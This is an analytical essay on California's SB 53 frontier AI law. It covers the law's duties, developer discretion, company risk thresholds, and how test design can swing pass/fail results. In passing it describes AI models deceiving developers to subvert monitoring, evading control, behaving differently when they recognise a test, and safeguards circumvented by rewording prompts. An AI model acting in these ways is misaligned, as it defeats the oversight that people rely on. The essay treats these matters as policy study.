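# Developer discretion under California's SB 53: no required tests, thresholds or deployment limits

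## What SB 53 requires and whom it covers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It requires the largest companies that build such models to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but lets them decide what goes into it. Two days before the final vote, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its bill analysis *SB 53* (2025), called this a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency and sets no particular standards for the disclosures. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get some power to check. New York and Illinois have since taken up similar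 frameworks.

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then commissioned a working group of academics to advise on regulation, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which used the phrase "trust but verify", that June. In July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced amendments that built the group's recommendations into the bill. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the bill passed the Assembly by 59 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. His office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB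 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented it as filling a gap left by the federal government. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Models and developers

Coverage depends first on how much computation was used to train a model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on a broad set of data, produces a general range of outputs and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later.

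A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use enough computing power for it to qualify. It is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory can qualify through its corporate group's revenue. Affiliates are entities that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it.

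Legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million late in the process, and business groups disliked having one at all. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that small firms can build risky models too. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, an example taken from the governor's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. The objection is a good one when applied to the published plan, because a firm with little revenue need not write one, however capable its model is. It is weaker against SB 53 as a whole, because a small firm above the computing threshold must still report incidents, be truthful in its statements, issue a short report at each release and protect whistleblowers.

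A firm that reaches the same abilities with less computing power has none of these duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that more efficient training may reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, so this gap may widen. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller developers may one day make further legislation necessary. Starting no later than 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them.

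### Catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in SB 53 refers to *catastrophic risk*, and the definition is narrower than the everyday phrase. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute in a material way to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

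- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both a large enough harm and a listed kind of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* puts the two in one list, which wrongly suggests that evading control is enough by itself. If a model carries out a cyberattack on its own, injures nobody and destroys $200 million of property, the conduct is on the statute's list but the damage is too small. If a model gives bad engineering advice and a bridge collapses under 60 people, the harm is large enough, but bad advice is not on the list.

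A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from lawful activity of the federal government, or from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software is also excluded, unless the model materially contributed to it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

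### Thresholds, tests and mitigations

AI companies developed the kind of plan SB 53 requires before any law called for it. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the legislature that it already published one and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Such a plan rests on three ideas.

A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer starts treating a model as able to pose a catastrophic risk. A biology threshold, for example, might be the ability to help someone with an ordinary science degree make a known biological weapon. SB 53 allows several tiers of thresholds, so a developer can attach stricter precautions to higher levels.

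Developers run *dangerous-capability tests* to find out whether a model has reached a threshold (the statute uses the broader word "assessment"). Testers may set the model tasks that resemble the steps of a harmful act, such as breaking into a computer network built for the test. Or they may give people access to the model and see how far they get. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a rough example of the second approach, a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialised training asked chatbots about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Within an hour the students had four candidates, an outline of how to produce them and the names of DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The result is alarming but far from a measurement, because nobody tried to make anything and the exercise, as the committee describes it, had no comparison group using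 only a search engine. A developer needs evidence on both points to know whether a model has crossed a threshold like the one above.

A *mitigation* is anything the developer does to lower the risk from a capability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs, limiting who gets access, or protecting its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) from theft. Mitigations can fail, so developers test them as well as the model. The MIT students, for example, got their answers by circumventing the chatbots' safeguards.

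### The duties, in the order a developer meets them

Two of the six main duties, the framework and the summaries of internal risk assessments, apply only to large frontier developers. The other four apply to every frontier developer, and three of those four include additional requirements for large developers.

The *frontier AI framework* comes first. It is the plan itself, which SB 53 defines as documented technical and organisational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer must write it, implement it, comply with it and publish it conspicuously on its website. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

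1. incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds that it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
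5. using third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, and deciding when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new disclosure;
7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that all this happens;
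10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It may redact passages when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must then describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

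A frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. Developers may put all this in a system card or model card, the technical document that many already issue with a new model.

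SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. A model that a company uses only internally triggers no such report, though serious risks may appear at that stage. However, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to OES in writing. OES runs an online portal that developers can use for these summaries and that members of the public can use to report incidents, according to Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

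If something goes wrong, every frontier developer has to report a *critical safety incident* to OES within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
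- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category requires no injury or damage. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That notice need not go to OES, and the 15-day report is still due. Summaries of SB 53 sometimes get this duty wrong. For example, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, assigned it only to large developers and left out deception. The public will learn of incidents mostly through an anonymised, aggregated report that OES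 must send to the legislature and the governor each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The state's Attorney General enforces these prohibitions, the publication and reporting duties, and compliance with the frameworks through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only large frontier developers face these penalties.

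*Whistleblower protection* covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, so these provisions do not protect outside testers. A frontier developer may not prevent a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, or punish the employee for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights. A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the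 investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

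## A duty to describe an approach, not to meet a standard

Most of the freedom that SB 53 gives developers comes from the wording of section 22757.12(a), the sentence that creates the duty to have a framework. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that "describes how" it "approaches" ten matters. The developer must therefore follow its own framework, but the words "describes" and "approaches" set almost no minimum for what the framework must contain.

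The developer must *write* the framework down, so unwritten good habits do not count. It must *implement* the framework by putting it into practice with the staff and procedures it mentions. It must also *comply with* the framework, so breaking a promise in it violates state law even if nobody is harmed. Finally, it must *publish* the framework, which lets outsiders compare the developer's conduct with its promises, except for any it redacts. None of these duties concerns the quality of the framework, so a company that promises one risk meeting a year complies by holding that meeting.

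Because the statute uses the word *describes*, it sets no standard for the developer to meet. A court can ask whether the description exists and whether it is true. If the statute said that a developer "shall define thresholds", a court could ask whether it had defined any, and perhaps whether they were sensible. The word *approaches* loosens the duty further, since a company can approach a problem with a fixed rule, with case-by-case judgement or with very little effort.

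The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill in much this way in September 2025, writing that developers would simply have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. "Whether" slightly understates the duty, because the statute uses only "how", and a developer with no method of assessing risk would have no framework to publish. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the duty by summarizing it as a requirement that frameworks show alignment with national and international standards and include independent assessments. The statute requires neither, only a description of how the developer approaches incorporating standards and using third parties.

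Legislators fixed the ten headings and left these decisions to the developer:

1. Standards and best practices: which ones to adopt, and how much of each.
2. Capability thresholds: which dangers get one, how high it lies, and what evidence shows that a model has reached it.
3. Mitigations: which measures to use and how well they must work. Because mitigations follow from the assessments under the second heading, a high threshold can postpone all of them.
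4. Review before deployment or extensive internal use: who conducts it, what counts as adequate, and what happens if the answer is no. The statute has no definition of "extensively".
5. Third parties: who they are, how independent they are, how much access they get, and arguably whether there are any.
6. Updates: what prompts one, beyond the compulsory yearly review. The developer also decides when a modified model differs enough to need a new transparency report, and so when another of its own duties applies.
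7. Security of unreleased weights: how strong it is, and against which attackers.
8. Critical safety incidents: how hard to look for them. The 15 days for reporting an incident run from its discovery.
9. Internal governance: who is responsible, and whether that person can overrule colleagues who want to release a model.
10. Internal use: which uses need an assessment, and how often. A developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of this kind, so one that makes few assessments has little to send.

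The text can be read as requiring developers to use third parties, but that reading depends heavily on the word "using". A July 2025 draft would have required a developer to describe "the extent to which, and how" it would use third parties, which allowed for no use at all. The enacted heading is just "using third parties", which might seem to presuppose some use. However, the transparency report must still state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and that could also be none.

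### Between planning and disclosure

Lawmakers can regulate a risk in at least four ways. They can prescribe a technology or a test, for instance by ordering every developer to run a particular biology test before release. They can require an outcome but let developers choose the method, for instance by forbidding the release of any model that raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen above a stated level. They can require each firm to study its own hazards, then write and follow a plan. Or they can require only disclosure, as when a restaurant must print the calories in a dish but may sell any dish it likes.

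In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer argued that planning rules suit cases in which regulators cannot easily measure the outcome and firms differ too much for one technique to work for all of them. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well.

SB 53 falls between a law that requires planning and one that requires only disclosure. It prescribes no technology and requires no outcome. The Senate Rules Committee wrote in its September 2025 floor analysis that the bill requires publication "rather than dictating safety standards". But unlike a pure disclosure law, SB 53 forbids a company from having no plan or dropping its plan, even if the company reports this truthfully.

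The duty is also weaker than an ordinary planning rule, because no one is responsible for judging the plan. American meat plants, for example, must analyse their own hazards and set their own control limits, but federal inspectors can find the resulting plan inadequate. A large frontier developer can break SB 53 by having no framework, skipping one of the ten matters, ignoring its framework or misdescribing it, but not merely by planning badly.

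SB 53 can fairly be described as a planning rule in form, since the developer must have protocols and carry them out. But it does not provide for a judgement of whether those protocols are adequate, which matters more than the form to anyone who wants to know what level of safety the law requires. The law also goes beyond transparency, although its sponsors presented it as a transparency measure and the legislature named it one, because developers must follow their protocols as well as publish them. The sponsors themselves described a duty to "write, publish, and follow" protocols.

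### A strict framework and a thin one

The table shows two invented frameworks. Each addresses all ten matters.

| Matter | Strict framework | Thin framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | The company adopts each new national standard within six months and explains every departure | A lawyer reads new standards once a year and recommends any that seem useful |
| 2. Thresholds | A model crosses the biology threshold if novices using it complete 20% more steps of a harmless laboratory task than novices with a search engine | A model crosses the threshold if the chief executive concludes that it could enable a mass-casualty attack without any other help |
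| 3. Mitigations | No release until the safeguards withstand two weeks of attack by paid experts | Above the threshold, the company adds the safeguards that management considers proportionate |
| 4. Review before deployment | A safety board reads all the evidence and can block release | The chief executive reads a one-page summary and decides |
| 5. Third parties | Two independent laboratories test every model for a month and publish their findings | The company invites outside testers when it expects them to be useful |
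| 6. Updates | Review every six months and after every incident; new tests after any further training | Review once a year; a model is substantially modified if it gets a new name |
| 7. Security of weights | Two people must approve each access, and hired intruders test the system | Passwords and an access log |
| 8. Incidents | A team monitors use around the clock and rehearses its response | Employees who notice an incident email the legal department |
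| 9. Governance | A safety officer reports to the board, not to the chief executive | The head of product is responsible |
| 10. Internal use | Tests for evasion of oversight before employees may use a new model | Managers discuss internal use at a quarterly meeting |

The thin framework is specific enough that an outsider with access to the company could check whether the chief executive read the summary and whether the managers met. But a company could keep every promise in it and still release a dangerous model. The framework's threshold is so high that the promise about mitigations may never take effect.

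Four passages in SB 53 might rule such a framework out.

The most promising is the definition of a framework as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A statement of company values would not meet this definition, and neither would an announcement that the company does not assess risk, but the thin framework seems to meet most of it. The Attorney General could best attack the promise of "proportionate" safeguards, arguing that a protocol fixes a procedure in advance and this promise does not. Even if a court agreed, the company could probably cure the defect by writing down who chooses the safeguards and when. The definition requires protocols meant to mitigate risk, but it does not require them to reduce risk to a reasonable level, or to any other.

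The penalty clause covers a large frontier developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so a company can't avoid a penalty by publishing an empty document and calling it a framework. But the word "compliant" adds no requirement of its own, because a document is compliant if it meets the requirements elsewhere in the chapter.

Legislators also told courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". In one of the act's opening findings, they called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers had reported too little to ensure transparency and protect the public. A court could rely on this finding to reject a framework so vague that no reader could tell what the developer had promised. It would have more trouble rejecting a clear but lax framework, since a clear account of weak precautions is still transparent. The drafting history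 weakens even the argument against vagueness. The July draft required a description "in specific detail", but legislators removed those words, and courts are usually reluctant to read deleted language back into a statute.

Finding (p) is the only place where the act mentions "due care". The legislature declares there that it intends to create more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The finding contains no "shall" and carries no penalty, and its "but" separates due care from the act's intended purpose. Wiener seems to have wanted it that way. He ended one of his social media messages about the July amendments with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

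The neighbouring subsection on transparency reports supports this reading. Under it, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or improve on industry best practice. It would be odd if best practice were optional in the report on a model but required, without any mention, in the framework behind it. So the thin framework very likely satisfies the statute, though there is some doubt about the line on mitigations.

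### No agency can supply the standard

Legislatures often pass a loosely worded duty and let an agency fill it in. SB 53 gives no agency that power over frameworks.

OES may adopt regulations only to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer may then follow the federal rules instead for incident reporting, but its framework duties stay the same. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations concern only which models and developers the law covers, so the department has no advisory role on the ten matters either.

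Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties over a weak framework. A court hearing the case could decide what "framework" or "protocols" means, but it could not write a list of tests. SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Private standards bodies may have more influence than any of these. If one published a detailed standard for testing frontier models, every large frontier developer would have to describe its approach to incorporating that standard, though for the company in the thin framework, the approach would be to have its lawyer read it.

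The usual argument for this restraint is that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. That is a good reason to keep test procedures out of a statute, but a weaker reason to stop an agency from setting them, because an agency can normally amend a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a law. SB 1047 would have created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards, and SB 53 never had an equivalent. The July draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General make rules, but only about which companies counted as large developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected even to that, partly because they thought bodies without expertise in the subject should not make such decisions.

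### What legislators cut after July 2025

SB 53 gave developers this discretion from the time it became a transparency bill. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it on 16 July 2025, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. How much developers would have to reveal about those protocols, and who would check, changed over the following weeks.

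The July draft called the plan a "safety and security protocol" and required it to describe its subjects "in specific detail". At the July hearing, the committee added capability thresholds, the action the developer would take at each one, and a yearly outside audit. The committee compared a developer without independent oversight to a student grading their own exam. It delayed the audits until 2030 because the auditing industry was young.

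The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol and identified any passages too unclear to determine compliance. Identifying unclear passages would have given developers some reason to avoid vague frameworks. Neither task would have helped much against the thin framework above, because the auditor would not have judged whether the plan was good enough.

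| Subject | July draft with the committee's amendments | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | "Specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each matter |
| Thresholds | The thresholds, how the developer checks them, and its response to each | Its approach to thresholds and to mitigations |
| Repeatability | How far outsiders can reproduce the assessments | No equivalent |
| Shutdown | Whether the developer can promptly shut down the copies it owns and controls | No equivalent |
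| Deployment decision | Published reasons, the process, and the limits of the assessments | Its approach to reviewing assessments and mitigations |
| First crossing of a threshold | Report to the Attorney General | No separate report |
| Risk from internal use | Published assessments, on a schedule stated in days | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |

Although the final text requires less detail than the July draft, some changes tightened the bill and made the developer's promise more binding. The final text requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks, whereas the July version required them only to "write, implement" and publish a protocol. It also adds headings on standards, review before deployment and internal governance. The July draft let a developer leave some of its foundation models out of the protocol if it explained how it chose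 them, but the enacted framework has to apply to all its frontier models.

According to the committee's September analysis, the general reason for the cuts was "to address opposition concerns". In July, the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had objected to the level of detail, calling the required disclosures "far too specific". They argued that a published protocol might tie a developer to one mitigation after a better one became available, and that publishing detailed cybersecurity practices would be like a bank posting the positions of its cameras and the routines of its guards. In September, the Chamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet thanked legislators for changing the level of detail.

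The trade groups' concern about security was reasonable, but the July draft already let developers redact whatever their cybersecurity required. Their concern about outdated mitigations was even weaker, because a developer could change its protocol at any time as long as it published and justified the change.

It is harder to establish who asked for each edit. According to the San Francisco Public Press, an amendment weakening the bill came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 29 August, and dozens more changes had followed by 5 September. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, attributed the changes to discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had held talks with TechNet, and Anthropic had given technical assistance. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead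 of "prescriptive technical mandates", but that does not show that it asked for any of the cuts. When the newspaper asked who had made the individual edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer. *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that the newspaper also requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and organisations had sent to other committees, but withheld direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption.

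## How developers choose capability thresholds and tests

SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify what a model must be able to do before a catastrophe should be expected. A large frontier developer decides which capabilities could lead to that much harm, then chooses tests to show whether a model has them.

### From casualties to a capability

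Developers can test whether a model answers questions about virology or helps volunteers through a harmless experiment, but no laboratory test measures deaths. To judge the risk of a mass-casualty attack from such results, a developer has to make assumptions that SB 53 does not specify: who the attacker is, what that person could do without the model, how deadly the attack would be, and how likely an attack must be before the risk is "material".

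Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups try to make a biological weapon over ten years and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding. On average, one succeeds. A model that doubles their chances adds one attack on average. If each group starts with a 0.01% chance, the same doubling adds a hundredth of an attack. Researchers call the improvement over what people can do without the model *uplift*, and a test of uplift could give the same result in both cases. The developer has to judge which case is more realistic, so two careful companies could set quite different thresholds.

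Uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information helps a little, because it lets a developer compare its model with a library or a search engine. But the exclusion covers only information, and a model that works out why someone's experiment failed may give help that no website offers.

Companies have picked their own baselines for judging how dangerous a model is. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares misuse risk with a world without generative AI, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a similar baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline tends to make the same model look less dangerous, because people in the baseline world already have better tools.

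The wording of a threshold can be vague, qualitative or measurable. In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) commits to releasing a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, so an outsider cannot tell in advance which models would fail. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is qualitative but much more specific. It defines the attacker (someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree), the task (making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon and using it) and the amount of help ("significantly"). Experts could disagree about what counts as "significantly", but they would be judging help for the same attacker and task.

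xAI used to have a measurable limit. In the version of its framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) accepted a model for deployment only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal set about biology and chemistry. A number does not automatically make a better threshold, however. This one measured how often the model refused, so a model that knew exactly how to make a weapon would pass as long as it kept refusing. It was a useful check on a safeguard, but it could not show what a thief with the model's weights might get out of it.

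### Five companies on biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep an SB 53 framework alongside an older policy. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), its Frontier Compliance Framework serves as its SB 53 document, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May that the *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under the California law and that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The thresholds below for these two companies come from the older policies.

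**Anthropic** (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use known types of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few hundred specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to new types, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would not need to recruit one. The weapons in question could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, which is far more than 50 casualties. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53's definition elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) revised the higher threshold in the 26 May version to match the threat more closely.

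**Google DeepMind** (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets its thresholds by the scale of harm. A model reaches the "critical" level if, in the company's reference scenarios, it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The April version introduced a lower "tracked" level for a material risk of attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

Version 2 of **Meta**'s framework, announced on 8 April 2026, starts from three outcomes: people with low or moderate skill get known weapons of medium impact, skilled people get weapons as bad as the worst known agents, or skilled people develop new weapons. Meta attaches scenarios and examples of the abilities they would require, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. It then rates the model as a whole. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to any scenario.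 It is "critical" if further development alone could do so, or if its release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta withholds the detailed steps of each scenario for security reasons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) treats biological and chemical abilities as one of three categories and grades models against two thresholds, High and Critical. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

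**xAI** (30 June 2026) describes how its models should treat dangerous requests but specifies no level of biological ability. The December version named three public benchmarks for biology. They tested practical virology with questions from dozens of experts, hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the ability to find a mistake in a laboratory protocol. The June version mentions only unnamed benchmarks that xAI "may utilize".

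| Company | Levels for biology | Tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help for people with basic training; replacement of rare specialists | No specific detail in advance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked; critical | "Early warning evaluations" | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | Three outcomes; three risk ratings | No fixed set | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
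| OpenAI | High; Critical | Internal evaluations and expert assessments, in a 2026 cybersecurity case | Decision-makers not named in that case |
| xAI | None stated | Benchmarks it "may utilize" | An "overall judgment" |

Because of these differences, the same model could meet one company's criteria but not another's. For example, a model might be little use to a novice but let a rich, expert laboratory develop a new pathogen. It could cross Anthropic's higher threshold and match Meta's third outcome. Google DeepMind's critical level refers only to attackers with low to medium resources, so on a literal reading the model would not reach it. All three companies could defend their choice, and SB 53 gives a court no basis for preferring one.

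### Cyberattack and loss of control

The contrast is sharper for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Meta describes a scenario in which a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software with much less time or money than expert teams, who would need at least a month. A tester could, in principle, check this by comparing the model with real teams. Google DeepMind refers only to enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale.

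*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, called the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity vague and its upper threshold, Critical, extremely high. Less than 16 months after that version appeared, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still preparing for release, had reached Critical.

For loss of control, xAI again had the only simple numerical limit. In December, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. This was a poor limit, since a model with a dishonesty rate of 49% would have passed. By June, xAI had dropped it too. A model reaches Google DeepMind's tracked level if it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine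 human control. This criterion addresses the danger much more directly but is far harder to measure.

Companies set firmer thresholds for automating their own research. Anthropic would treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reached double its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Google DeepMind's equivalent threshold is a model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Both companies can observe this change in their own work, but nobody can study a representative sample of bioterrorists. Some of the most concrete thresholds in these policies therefore cover automated research, which SB 53 does not mention in its list of dangerous conduct.

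### Tests without a pass mark

SB 53 requires no particular benchmark and no minimum score. It does not tell developers how hard to try to bring out a model's full ability, and it does not require an outside tester or a result that others can reproduce. (SB 1047 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them.)

*Elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, can matter more than the choice of test questions. A tester who gives a model one attempt and no tools sees only what it does with little effort, while an attacker may give it hundreds of attempts, a web browser, specialist software and a program that breaks the work into steps. Google DeepMind seeks to apply "appropriate" tools and computing power in its tests. Meta aims for "maximum elicitation" and typically tests a version without safeguards, so that refusals do not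 hide the model's abilities. A developer could leave both of these sensible practices out of its framework without breaking SB 53.

Developers also decide when to test. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, but assesses a later version only if its abilities have grown enough to cast doubt on the earlier conclusion. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The company also sets "alert thresholds", meant to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model triggers an alert but the company judges it to be far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold as part of its response. This is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but an outsider who doesn't know where it was set can't tell whether the change corrected it or just prevented further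 alerts.

Outside testing is similarly optional. Google DeepMind and Meta involve external experts where they consider it appropriate. Anthropic is working towards regular outside review of its risk reports but guarantees it only in limited cases. The main one is when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information. Crossing a biology threshold does not by itself require outside review, though a trust that helps govern the company can ask for one.

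Even serious tests can leave room for disagreement. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as xAI acknowledged in December. Meta counts tests that consistently fail to predict a model's later behaviour as one way to lose control of it. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, described the April version of the framework as an improvement but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

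### How one model can pass and fail

xAI's former limit of 1 in 20 shows how much these choices matter. The limit in this example is real, but the results are invented. Suppose that a company puts 200 restricted biology questions to a model, once each and in plain language, and the model answers six.

| What the company does | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the answers | 6 of 200 (3%) | Pass |
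| Allows for chance, using the top of a 95% confidence interval | About 6.4% | Fail |
| Asks each question five times and counts it if the model answers once | About 28 of 200 (14%) | Fail |
| Asks once, with wording designed to get round refusals | 24 of 200 (12%) | Fail |
| Keeps that wording and adds 300 cruder questions, all of which the model refuses | 24 of 500 (4.8%) | Pass |

The model is the same in every row. The figure for five attempts assumes that the model has an independent 3% chance of answering on each attempt, so its chance of answering at least once is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. If it always answered the same six questions and refused the rest, the rate would stay at 3%. A tester could tell these cases apart only by repeating the test. The last row is the most troubling, because adding questions seems to make the test more thorough. xAI's framework set an unusually precise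 limit, but it didn't specify the number of attempts, the allowance for chance or the mix of questions, so the company still had most of the choices in the table.

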